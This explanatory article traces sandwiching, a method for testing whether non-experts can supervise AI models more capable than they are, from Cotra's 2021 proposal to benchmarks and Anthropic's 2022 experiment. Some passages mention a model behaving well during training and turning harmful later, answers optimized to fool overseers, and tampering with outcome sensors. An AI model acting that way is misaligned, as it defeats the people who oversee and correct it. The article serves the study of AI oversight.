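# Sandwiching: an AI oversight experiment proposed before suitable models existed, and the studies that followed

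## The 2021 proposal and what it said had to wait

Sandwiching is an experiment that tests whether people can supervise an AI model that is better than they are at a task. Non-experts, who understand the task but cannot do it or check it reliably without help, supervise the model. Experts, who are better at the task than the model, then judge the outcome. The name comes from the model's position between the two groups. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a long blog post from March 2021, proposed the experiment. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, but wrote in a personal capacity and asked readers to push back.

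The experiment belongs to the study of scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that still work when the systems are more capable than their supervisors. Developers train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples suited to a particular job. Fine-tuning costs orders of magnitude less than training from scratch. In training on human feedback, the examples are people's judgments. People compare the model's answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the original model toward answers that the second model scores highly. This can produce better answers than the judges could have written, since recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one, but it stops working when the judges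 can no longer recognize a good answer.

The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* raises this worry about dependence on human judgment, arguing that much alignment research focuses on techniques that might work now but will predictably fail on superhuman systems. A more recent essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem. Sandwiching is an attempt to study a harder version early, while people can still check the answers.

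### GPT-3 and the health question

Cotra started from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Its training text included a vast amount of writing about symptoms and remedies, and its answers to certain prompts suggested that it could use that material. Cotra thought it had the potential to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But training had made GPT-3 good at continuing text, not at giving advice, so it tended to answer a health question with whatever a random internet user might have written next. This left a gap between the advice the model could produce and the advice a sick person could get from it. The problem was how people who understood less about illness than the model did could close that gap, and how they would know they had closed it.

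Cotra called models of this kind "narrowly superhuman." They need only have the potential to beat some sizable group of people, such as the workers who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, at one kind of task. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, beats everyone, but Cotra thought it a poor case to study because the rules of Go determine who won, and that signal is enough to train the program to its full strength. Cotra was more interested in "fuzzy" tasks like health advice, where no simple automatic signal is enough and training has to rely on human judgment.

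In the comments, alignment researcher Abram Demski questioned the label "narrowly superhuman". If it applied to GPT-3 on medical advice, he asked, on what subject involving language would it not apply? He also questioned what the model contained. GPT-3 might have something like an accurate picture of medicine, overlaid with the mistakes of the people it imitated, or it might have only a jumble of things people say about medicine, with nothing to separate good advice from nonsense. In the second case, Demski thought the project was basically doomed, because only some outside filter for truth could separate them. He guessed that reality lay between the two.

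Cotra granted that the framing was awkward. The important thing was to find tasks where a model does poorly mostly because it is misaligned, not because it lacks the capability. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a model that cannot do a task gives much the same bad answers as one that can but has not yet been made to do it. Sandwiching is appealing partly because it offers a way to check which is the cause.

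### The design

Researchers first fine-tune a model on experts' demonstrations of a task and their feedback on the model's attempts, which shows what the model can do under good supervision. They then try to match that performance without the experts, using a different process that non-experts can carry out. A match means the process has made up for the missing expertise, while any shortfall measures how much supervision is still lacking.

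Cotra gave three examples:

- **Coding.** Software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot program then try to get equally good code from a model.
- **Long answers in economics or physics.** Specialists train a model to answer questions at length. People who know very little of the subject try to match the result.
- **Translation.** People fluent in two languages train a model to translate between them. People who are fluent in only one of the two then try to do as well.

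Cotra guessed that the non-experts would need some mixture of four kinds of help. The first was assistance from models trained for the purpose, which might explain technical terms or find and summarize relevant papers. The second was breaking the problem into pieces and dividing them among many people. In the comments, Cotra gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. One person with a lot of time could study every neighborhood in every city, or many copies of that person could each check a single feature of a single neighborhood and pass a verdict upward. The third was having the model explain its own work in simpler terms that connect to things its overseers understand. A commenter suggested going further and having the model work in a way overseers could follow from the start, for instance by looking facts up in recorded searches that they can read. The fourth was finding ways to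 get a good training signal from weak or noisy feedback.

Sandwiching is a test for such methods, not a method itself, and it makes the researchers' job harder than it has to be. A company that wants a good coding model will hire good programmers to train it. Cotra stressed this contrast because an obvious objection was that the proposal sounded like ordinary product development, with making a model more useful relabeled as safety work. A business would pick easy tasks and the best overseers it could afford, or build a larger model. Researchers in a sandwiching project instead keep the model's size fixed, do without the best overseers, and look for techniques that carry over to other subjects and to much larger models.

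Cotra's main argument for sandwiching was that people will eventually have to supervise models more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything, and that the best preparation is to practice on whatever comes closest today. Conceptual research, by comparison, was hard to enter and evaluate. Experiments in toy worlds and simple games might not carry over to large systems, and mainstream work on making models reliable paid no special attention to models that knew more than their supervisors. Sandwiching would also make it fairly clear whether anyone had made progress.

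Sandwiching does not address some of the risks that worry alignment researchers most. Cotra's example was the "treacherous turn," in which a model behaves well during training because it is aware of being trained, and causes harm later. Cotra conceded that the suggested projects did little to expose this, but replied that no equally practical line of work addressed it directly either. That comparison seems fair, but the gap remains. Helping non-experts match experts on translation shows that a model can be supervised on that task, but not how it would act if it had something to gain from deceiving them.

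Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, read a draft and thought sandwiching was much more ambitious than getting GPT-3 to output the health information it contained. Sandwiching requires, in a certain sense, a system that performs better than its training data. Yudkowsky thought it posed a real alignment problem, because a capable system that searches for answers people approve of may find answers that fool them. Researchers could try to build a system that does not fool people who are easily fooled, then ask people who are harder to fool whether they had succeeded. The check would work only while the system was too weak to fool both groups, and only if the researchers did not try too many times.

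### Keeping the experts out of training

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented on the post that sandwiching was its most promising idea, and that many readers would miss the requirement that made it interesting. The experts must be "completely and totally absent from the training process," and no data from them may enter it. Cotra agreed and said the post should have stressed this more as a major goal.

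The rule applies to the model that the non-experts supervise, so experts can still train a separate model at the start of the experiment. That model, the experts' verdicts, or an answer key can serve as the expert reference, which researchers may use only to score the result. Yudkowsky's caution about repeated attempts is relevant to the same rule, because a team that keeps adjusting its method until the experts approve is using their knowledge, even if no expert ever labeled a training example.

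Charlie Steiner, another commenter, gave a good illustration of what happens without the rule, although he meant it as an objection. He feared that the problem would prove too easy. Anyone who wanted expert medical advice from GPT-3 could fine-tune it on a corpus of expert medical advice. That might well produce a better medical model. It would teach nobody how to supervise a model on questions where no such corpus exists, which is the situation the experiment is supposed to imitate. Cotra's hope of carrying the results further also rested on the rule. If the same aids let several groups of people at different levels of ability match their betters, and no expert knowledge had gone into the aids, there was no particular reason for them to fail once a model slightly surpassed the best humans. (An appendix to the post sketches tests for models that surpass all experts.)

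Wentworth doubted that anyone would get that far soon. He gave an 80% chance that solving the sandwich problem in a way that generalizes across domains would require major conceptual progress on outer alignment, the problem of giving a system a training objective that matches what people want. He argued that feedback from people who cannot judge an answer rewards answers that look good to them. He also expected the most impressive demonstrations to come from projects that sidestepped this difficulty, because their outputs would be optimized to look good to humans.

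Cotra replied that researchers had not yet put much effort into the problem, so it could be anything from "pretty easy" to "very hard." Wentworth answered that people had faced very similar problems in business for centuries, which already provided plenty of evidence. A business owner who wants a contract knows roughly what it should achieve, and the lawyer knows the law, but neither has the other's knowledge. If sandwiching had a general solution, the two together would produce a contract as good as one from an owner who was also a legal expert. In his experience of similar cases, they usually do not. He had seen the same with product designers who cannot code and with people taking out a mortgage from a well-meaning salesman.

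Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, argued that AI differs from business in this respect. A business owner could write a good contract after studying the relevant law for a year, which is impractical in real life, but with AI, a large team of copies of a non-expert might reach the expert's level by dividing up the work. Wentworth saw no reason to think that many short stretches of thought add up to one long one. Neither side had data. The contracts are decent evidence that the problem is old and hard to solve, but weaker evidence about what a method could do with an adviser that researchers can copy, retrain and question as often as they like. A success in one subject would not refute Wentworth's prediction, because it was about solutions that generalize.

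Sandwiching also assumes that the experts are right. Steiner asked what the design would mean for moral questions, where the people giving feedback and the experts may hold different values without either group being mistaken. About twenty months later, a reviewer returned to this point under Cotra's post, noting that people mostly agree on the standards for judging medical advice. When people disagree on the standards, there is no expert reference to score against. Wentworth thought such disputes were a minor part of the alignment problem, but they do limit which tasks researchers can use for the experiment.

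### What could start in 2021

Cotra thought the more ambitious projects might not yet be possible, because models might still be too weak to meaningfully help human evaluators or exceed what those evaluators could recognize as good. But the leading models were growing quickly, and Cotra thought the projects could become possible "within a couple of years." Until then, researchers could continue simpler work on human feedback and look for chances to go beyond what the evaluators could judge.

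So it is only partly right to describe sandwiching as an experiment designed to wait. Part of the program could begin at once, and the rest depended on two separate conditions:

1. The model had to be better at the task than the non-experts and worse than the experts. In other words, its performance had to fall inside the lay-expert interval, the range between what unaided non-experts and experts can do.
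2. A model had to be good enough at helping non-experts judge answers, by explaining, summarizing or arguing.

A model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. It may translate far better than someone who speaks no French and still be unable to show that person why one rendering is right and another wrong. Two of Cotra's four kinds of help, model assistants and models that explain themselves, depend directly on the second condition. The other two are splitting a task among many people, which does not depend on it, at least in its basic form, and statistical methods for cleaning up noisy feedback, which also do not.

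The first condition was new in 2021 and arguably only half met. Cotra wrote that until about 2019 researchers had hardly any access to models that could exceed human performance on fuzzy tasks, and that most alignment research agendas dated from before then. The closest thing to a precedent was 2020 work by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, on a team led by Paul Christiano, which trained language models to summarize text from human feedback. Because the training used people's judgments as well as their demonstrations, the model could improve on human-written summaries instead of just imitating them. Cotra set a stricter standard for sandwiching, which was that the model should also be capable of outperforming its trainers' evaluations. When a commenter suggested that the proposal described common practice, Cotra replied that nobody had published work that met this standard.

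The simpler work did go ahead. In January 2022, Kahn (2022) reported in a *Fortune* newsletter on OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human feedback to follow instructions. Kahn described it as safer and more trustworthy than the original, though not quite as good on some academic benchmarks, and thought most businesses would happily accept the trade. InstructGPT narrowed the gap Cotra had started from, between what GPT-3 could do and what users could get out of it, but it was not a sandwiching experiment because it did not set out to show that non-experts could match experts. The reviewer who looked back on Cotra's post after twenty months noticed the same pattern. A cottage industry had grown up around fine-tuning models on human feedback, but there had not been "all that much" sandwiching. The reviewer attributed this to the research environment, in which deliberately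 handicapping a model to understand something is a less catchy project than making it perform.

The research faced obstacles besides weak models. Only a few organizations offered jobs doing it, which Cotra saw as a big bottleneck, even though a generalist with a software engineering background could plausibly retrain for the work in six to twelve months. Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to make this research a priority and was not taking applications on the topic, though it did call for proposals in several technical areas that October.

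### Four criteria for a project

In August 2021, five months after the proposal, Daniel Ziegler wrote *Some criteria for sandwiching projects*, a short post that turned Cotra's idea into a checklist. Most of the criteria concern the choice of task. Ziegler's "labelers," the people whose judgments supply the training data, correspond to Cotra's non-experts. Rohin Shah summarized the post that month in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of research.

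A project needs an *aligned metric*, an evaluation based on experts or some other source of truth that shows whether the model has done what people wanted. This is another name for the expert reference. The project also needs a *narrowly superhuman model*, one that can do the task better than the labelers. Ziegler suggested checking this by training a model directly on the aligned metric to see how well it performs, while admitting that this might be expensive. The check resembles the first stage of Cotra's design. It also helps address Demski's doubt, because a model that performs well after such training evidently had the capability.

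*Headroom*, Ziegler's third requirement, is the gap between what simple methods get from a model and what it could do if well supervised. If ordinary feedback from non-experts already brings out nearly all of the model's ability, a better method has little room to improve on it. Ziegler added that the simple methods should fall short mainly because they train toward the wrong objective, and distinguished a weaker and a stronger case. In the weaker case, a larger model improves the score, but a better objective would get much better performance from a model of the same size, as in the summarization work. In the stronger case, larger models do no better, or stay far below the best possible performance however large they become. Ziegler preferred the stronger case as the closer match to the future problem. In both cases, researchers must achieve the improvement with access only to the labelers,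 not the metric, as Wentworth's rule also requires.

The remaining item was a *natural plan of attack*, an approach the researchers expect to make the model stronger than the labelers who train it. Ziegler wanted it to be as simple as possible and advised against elaborate schemes for breaking tasks into ever smaller parts until someone had shown they were needed. This differs somewhat from Cotra, who cared a lot about methods that carry over to other subjects and to other scales. Ziegler valued both qualities but tentatively treated them as secondary for now. Shah noticed that the checklist also puts less weight on fuzzy tasks, for which good metrics are hard to find.

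Ziegler was as cautious as Cotra about whether suitable models were available. He thought that using labelers who lack expertise in coding, physics, law or medicine would be a very interesting challenge, but that it might be hard to find sufficiently powerful models for now. The alternative was to handicap the labelers by limiting how long they could think or how much they could see. A commenter on Cotra's post had already suggested a similar approach, in which people who could solve the task would be given too little time or only some of the facts.

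Ziegler worked through one such case. A model reads a document long enough to nearly fill its context, the amount of text it can take in at once, and answers questions about it. The labelers who train it see only snippets of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The questions should require combining information from several parts of the document. William Saunders, another researcher, had suggested a plan that uses three models. One learns to judge whether a snippet supports a given answer. Another searches the whole text for the quotation most likely to persuade the first model, and a third learns to pick the answer with the best support. Ziegler then scored the project on each criterion.

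| Criterion | Score | Ziegler's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned metric | 5 out of 5 | People who can read the full document can decide whether the answer is right. |
| Narrowly superhuman model | 3 out of 5 | The model outdoes the labelers only because of an artificial limit. Questions answerable from one snippet make oversight too easy, and harder ones may defeat current models. |
| Headroom | 2 out of 5 | A model trained on short documents, or not specially trained at all, might do nearly as well. A larger model would be one of the best ways to improve. |
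| Plan of attack | 4 out of 5 | Several reasonable approaches exist, but this one may miss the most interesting questions, and a snippet can mislead out of context. |

Ziegler hoped that other projects could do somewhat better. The two low scores reflect the state of models in 2021 as much as the choice of task, since a stronger model could have handled questions that require reading the whole document. Restricting the labelers gets around Cotra's first condition, because almost any competent model can outperform someone who has seen only a fragment of the text. Ziegler acknowledged that this strains the analogy to the future. The labelers lack only a few pages, which they would understand at once if given them, whereas a non-expert faced with a physics derivation can have every page and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

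## When models performed between lay people and experts

Cotra's first condition, that a model perform better than lay people but worse than experts, holds only for a limited time on any given task. That period begins when a model overtakes unaided non-experts and ends when experts can no longer grade it reliably. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, let researchers estimate when both happened.

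An invented example shows why the lay and expert scores both matter. Members of the public and tax accountants answer the same 100 tax questions, which the courts will eventually settle. The public gets 40 right and the accountants get 80.

- **Year one: the model answers 30 correctly.** The public already knows more than the model, so there is nothing to test.
- **Year three: the model answers 60.** The public can no longer supervise it from their own knowledge, and the accountants can still tell whether some other way of supervising it has worked.
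- **Year five: the model answers 90.** The accountants are wrong on 20 questions. The model gets 14 of those right and repeats the accountants' mistake on the other six. It also gets four questions wrong that the accountants got right. If the accountants' answers serve as the key, the model appears to make 18 mistakes, and 14 of them are correct answers. A non-expert who talked the model into the accountants' view on those 14 would seem to have improved it.

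A model can still be suitable for sandwiching after it outscores experts on a test, because the answer key may still be good enough to grade it. People often recognize a right answer they would not have found, and question writers usually have more time for each question than test takers.

### Exam questions in 57 subjects

The best record of models performing between lay people and experts comes from MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Mechanical Turk workers scored 34.5%, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model fine-tuned on other sets of questions, scored 48.9%. The estimate for experts was 89.8%. The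 paper included these figures by January 2021, so by this measure models were already between lay people and experts two months before Cotra published the proposal.

GPT-3's lead over the crowd workers was small, however. It scored 43.9% with up to five solved examples in the prompt, and only about 37.7% without them. Its accuracy also varied widely by subject. It answered 69% of the questions on US foreign policy correctly but 26% of those on college chemistry, about the same as guessing.

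The expert figure combines estimates for 57 subjects. Where exam statistics existed, Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is around 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Elsewhere they made what they called an educated guess. No one is a top candidate in all 57 subjects, so a model could outscore any single professional on the whole test while specialists in each subject could still correct it. Anyone planning an experiment would do better to look at one subject at a time.

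The lay figure is the bigger problem. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that careful, paid participants without expertise averaged 57.2% on a sample of the same questions, almost 23 points above the crowd workers. The higher figure suits sandwiching better, because the design assumes non-experts who make a serious effort. By that standard, GPT-3 was still below the lay level when Cotra wrote.

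DeepMind's Gopher cleared the higher bar, an average of 57.2%, in December 2021. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives its score as 60.0%. Chinchilla, a smaller but better-trained model, scored 67.6% in March 2022, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The 57.2% average leaves out a participant who scored 84%. Including that person would raise it to about 63%, which Chinchilla exceeded but Gopher did not. The date when models first outperformed non-experts therefore ranges from January 2021 or earlier to March 2022, depending on who counts as a non-expert.

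Bowman and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other human scores on MMLU, and added in a footnote that, as far as they understood, theirs was the first attempt to put its questions to people. But the MMLU paper gives a crowd-worker score in the same paragraph as the expert estimate they used for comparison, and the Gopher paper had repeated that score eleven months before they wrote. They gave no reason for leaving it out, and the simplest explanation is that they overlooked it. The mistake does not affect their measurements, but it may have left readers thinking that there was no lay score to compare models with before 2022.

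Models improved faster than forecasters at the time expected. A group of 77 professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022, almost exactly what the careful participants scored. Gopher reached that score six months early. The group's forecast for June 2023 was 63.4%, which Chinchilla passed fifteen months early. Cotra's guess that the more ambitious projects might become possible "within a couple of years" was about right for this condition, if anything a little slow.

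By September 2024, a model had scored above the expert estimate. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported 92.3% for o1-preview, an early version of a model trained to reason at length before answering. Another model may have passed the estimate earlier. Counting from Gopher, the best models scored between lay people and experts for less than three years.

### Graduate science

GPQA, released in 2023, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The name stands for "Google-proof" questions and answers, meaning that a web search is not enough to answer them. *Safetywashing* (2024), a critical review of AI safety benchmarks, quotes the GPQA creators' hope that the difficulty of the questions "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments."

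GPT-4 scored 39%, five points above non-experts (34%) and 26 points below experts (65%). Its score could rise considerably if the model has chemistry knowledge that the test did not bring out, but very little if it lacks that knowledge.

Eighteen months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI reported that o1 was the first model to beat the people with PhDs it had recruited to answer the questions in GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. o1 scored 77.3%, and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored 50.6%. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI cautioned that the result showed only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

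The average also hides large differences between subjects. On a single attempt, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Without the experts' scores for each subject, it is impossible to tell when models overtook them in each one, but physics clearly raised o1's average considerably. A sandwiching experiment in chemistry may still have been possible after the model's overall score passed the experts'.

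GPQA remained useful for grading models after they outscored the experts. Its answer key comes from the question writers, and other specialists in the same field match it only about two thirds of the time. Some of those mismatches are the specialists' mistakes, and some may be errors in the key. The key can still show whether supervision has improved a model that is well short of a perfect score, but as the model approaches one, its mistakes become hard to distinguish from errors in the key.

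### Diagnosis and triage

Cotra's starting example was health advice from GPT-3, and researchers later tested something close to it. They wrote 48 short descriptions of illnesses, both common and severe, and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. In results published in early 2023, GPT-3, which had no special medical training, listed the correct diagnosis in 88% of cases. This placed it between lay people who could search the internet, at 54%, and primary care physicians, at 96%.

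The researchers also asked how urgently each patient needed care, a decision known as triage. GPT-3 did no better than lay people at judging whether a patient needed attention the same day. It was right in 71% of cases, compared with 74% for lay people and 91% for physicians. The same model, reading the same descriptions, therefore performed between lay people and physicians on one question but not on the other.

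In 2023, *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* compared GPT-4 with three physicians on 45 cases. GPT-4's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 44 cases and the physicians' in 41. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the result shows GPT-4 level with the physicians. Both triaged 30 of the 45 cases correctly. These scores are not directly comparable with those from the earlier 48 cases, because physicians did much better at triage on those cases and a diagnosis counted as correct if it was among three answers, which is a looser test.

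| Task | Non-experts | Model inside the interval | Experts | Model level with or past experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 34.5% (crowd workers); 57.2% (careful participants) | GPT-3, 43.9%, by January 2021; Gopher, 60.0%, December 2021 | 89.8% (estimate) | o1-preview, 92.3%, September 2024 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 34% | GPT-4, 39%, 2023 | 65%; just under 70% on Diamond | o1, 77.3% on Diamond, September 2024 |
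| Diagnosis | 54% | GPT-3, 88%, early 2023 | 96% | GPT-4, 97.8%, against 91.1% for physicians on other cases, 2023 |
| Triage | 74% | None: GPT-3 scored 71% | 91% | GPT-4, 66.7%, the same as physicians on other cases, 2023 |

The dates are when the results were published, and GPT-3 was more than two years old when the medical results came out. Models may have performed between lay people and experts at diagnosis for most of that time before anyone measured it.

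### A good score and a useful assistant

Benchmarks date only the first of Cotra's two conditions. They do not show when a model became able to help non-experts judge answers.

In an early example, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could correctly complete a statement of the order of operations in arithmetic, but then worked out (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. Its confidence was also an unreliable guide, differing from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects. Gopher's confidence tracked its accuracy much better on the same test. How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy should matter a good deal to anyone deciding when to believe it, but the accuracy score doesn't measure this.

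OpenAI's o1, the first model to beat PhDs on GPQA, works through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before it answers. Overseeing it was difficult partly because OpenAI chose to show users a summary written by the model instead of the raw chain of thought, for reasons that included competitive advantage. A summary might be easier for a lay person to follow, but it is also harder to check.

The medical results support the same conclusion. In one reply, GPT-3 stated that smoking during pregnancy was safe, which someone who had seen only the model's 88% on diagnosis would have had little reason to expect. The dates in the table are best read as the earliest times when a suitable model was available to supervise in a sandwiching experiment on each task. Researchers had to test a model with people to find out whether it could help with the supervising.

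### When the experts' own answers were wrong

In 2026 the assumption that experts outperform the model failed in a more serious way than when a model outscored test-takers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems, with numerical answers that were hard to guess, from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI, while experts in neighboring specialties would need considerably longer. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, so they could modify existing code or notes. Anyone else had to find the paper, rebuild the calculation and then change it.

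OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for less than $3 each on average. It worked without human hints, but could search the web and write and run its own code. No other model solved the one it missed either. That problem required an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution departed somewhat from the question's terms.

Chandra and colleagues initially gave Astra a lower score because they marked several more of its answers wrong. When they looked again and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each of these cases, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. This is the situation in year five of the tax example, and the people who had made the mistakes were about the best authorities available.

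If a sandwiching experiment had used the original solutions as its expert reference, non-experts would have lost marks for accepting Astra's correct answers where those solutions were wrong. Expert judgment was still useful, because the physicists could recognize the right answer once a disagreement led them to recheck their work. But the model's answers were now prompting corrections to the key meant to grade them. Rechecking disagreements also misses any problem on which the expert and the model made the same mistake. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely.

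Weaker models still performed well below the experts. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 of the problems, and two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. Some of their errors would have been obvious to a specialist. For instance, Gemini and GLM used formulas that hold only in five dimensions on a problem set in four. Researchers who want a model that performs between lay people and experts can therefore choose a weaker one. But Cotra wanted practice on whatever came closest to the future problem, and a weaker model is further from it.

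Physicists also kept an advantage in work that comes before the calculation. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents were poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler related problem when the original proved too hard. Models may still perform between lay people and experts on these tasks, but physicists only partly agree on what makes a problem interesting, so it would be difficult to write an answer key for choosing one.

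### Restricting the non-experts

Researchers can also create an interval artificially, as Ziegler suggested, by limiting the non-experts' time or hiding some of the material from them.

Bowman and colleagues' second task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. People with no time limit answer about 93.5% of the questions correctly, far more than the model's best score of 66.9%, so the model would not have scored between lay people and experts. Bowman and colleagues therefore gave participants five minutes, though reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30. Under this limit, unaided participants answered about 49% correctly.

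With this approach, the expert reference stays reliable however strong the model becomes, because the questions are about a story that a competent adult can read, and anyone with half an hour can check the answer. That big advantage looks more valuable after the physics results than it would have in 2021.

The main drawback is the loss of realism that Ziegler had acknowledged. Some participants dealt with the time limit by asking the assistant for a quotation containing the answer, so that they could check the quotation against the story. That method would be much less useful to someone who cannot follow the chemistry in a chemistry paper.

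A time limit also leaves participants less time to supervise the model. On the untimed exam questions, participants took about eleven turns of conversation per question and restarted the conversation twice on average, which let them ask again and compare the replies. On the timed stories, they took about six turns and almost never restarted. Hiding the text avoids this problem because people who cannot see the story can still question the model for as long as they like. With either method, the researchers decide how large the gap between non-experts and experts is, so a result such as "non-experts closed half the gap" depends partly on whether the non-experts had five minutes or ten.

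### Beyond the best experts

Sometimes no single expert can grade a model's answer, but specialists can each rule out possibilities in their own field. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a way to score a model using such judgments. For each multiple-choice question, the method picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that area whether it is correct, which usually only rules that option out.

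Suppose there are K options and the model's true accuracy is A. When the model is right, it never picks the option that the specialist has ruled out. When it is wrong, it picks that option one time in K − 1. The share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option, q, is therefore

q = 1 − (1 − A) / (K − 1),

and rearranging gives the accuracy:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. This estimate is noisier than one from a full answer key. At 70% accuracy, researchers need almost four times as many partial judgments as full answers to be equally sure of the result.

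The method helps when each expert knows only part of the subject but is right about that part. It would not have corrected the physics answer key, because the specialists had made errors in their own fields. It also requires a list of options for specialists to rule out, and most advice does not come with one.

In the appendix to the 2021 post, Cotra sketched three ideas for models that surpass every expert. The first keeps two groups of people but gives both help. In Cotra's example, a model picks stocks better than the best hedge fund analysts. Analysts and ordinary people would each train a version of it, using the same assistant models and the same ways of dividing up the work. If this help makes up for missing expertise, the two versions should behave alike. Similar behavior would be decent evidence that the method does not depend on who uses it, but weaker evidence that the answers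 are right, because an assistant that misleads ordinary people might mislead analysts in the same way.

Researchers could also use hindsight, by comparing a stock-predicting model trained on the judgments of assisted analysts with one trained on actual prices over the following year. If the first model did about as well as the second, the analysts' judgments had brought out most of what the model could do. Cotra thought this was a reasonable check in research but found it scary to depend on outcomes for training, because a sufficiently capable system might eventually tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to measure them. Hindsight is also slow, and for some advice it is never available, since a patient who follows one treatment does not find out what the other would have done.

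The most speculative idea was to use interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings to explain how it produces its outputs. Cotra suggested starting with AlphaGo Zero and building tools that would let professional Go players learn something new about the game by probing the program. Analysts could later use similar tools to judge whether a stock-picking model was actually aimed at picking the best stocks. Go is a convenient place to begin because players can test what they learn by playing, whereas doctors would have to test what they learn from a medical model on patients.

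## The first test, in 2022, and its reanalysis

On November 4, 2022, twenty months after Cotra's post, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, published the first experiment based on it. Cotra gave them feedback on the work. The researchers described sandwiching as "as-yet-untested" and ran the experiment to find out whether any existing task and model would satisfy its constraints, which they doubted at the outset. They wanted to show that careful people did poorly at a task on their own, and that the same people did much better when they could talk to a model. These goals roughly match Cotra's two conditions.

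The researchers tested ordinary conversation as an oversight method, calling it a "trivial baseline strategy." They wanted a simple starting point for comparison with more elaborate methods such as debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge. They did not expect conversation to be the method that eventually worked.

### How the experiment worked

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anthropic had fine-tuned it on human feedback to be helpful in conversation. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, hired ten participants, five for the MMLU exam questions and five for the QuALITY questions about short stories. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it or any other outside help. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers,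 but the researchers found that all ten made a serious effort. Each sent several pages of questions and comments.

Participants saw a question with four possible answers beside a chat window. On MMLU, the assistant received the question only when the participant typed or pasted it in. On QuALITY, it received the whole story at the start, and a timer submitted the participant's selected answer after five minutes. A reset button cleared the assistant's memory of the conversation but left the text on the participant's screen. Resetting was useful because the assistant rarely contradicted itself, and after one mistake it tended to give later answers consistent with that mistake.

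In the instructions for the story task, the researchers warned that people who simply asked the assistant for the answer would get less than three quarters of the questions right. They wanted to know whether participants could reach 80% or 90%, and suggested asking the assistant for the best arguments for and against each choice or having it criticize its own replies. Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale and then saw the correct answer.

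For comparison, the researchers tested the model alone. In the simplest version, they gave it the question and took the option it rated most probable. On MMLU, they also tried including five solved questions in the prompt. In the best version, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer picked one of the 20, and the first model used that reasoning to answer.

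### People and model together

| Who answered | MMLU (% correct) | Five-minute QuALITY (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Unaided people, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, plain question | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, five solved examples | 61.9 | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
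| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tasks, people working with the assistant beat the model's best solo score by about ten points. They beat unaided people by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. Everyone whose results the researchers counted scored above 71% with the assistant.

One way to judge the size of the gain is to ask how much of the distance from the best model score to the expert score it covered:

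- **MMLU:** (75.4 − 65.6) / (90.0 − 65.6) = 9.8 / 24.4, or about 40%.
- **QuALITY:** (76.8 − 66.9) / (93.5 − 66.9) = 9.9 / 26.6, or about 37%.

People with the model did better under the weighted vote, covering about 51% of the distance on MMLU and 72% on QuALITY. The vote combines four people's answers by multiplying the probabilities they gave each option, so someone who is only guessing has no influence. It may be the fairer comparison, since the researchers described the MMLU expert estimate as the hypothetical score of a committee, and the QuALITY figure also comes from a group, whose members were "experts" only in that they had time to read the story.

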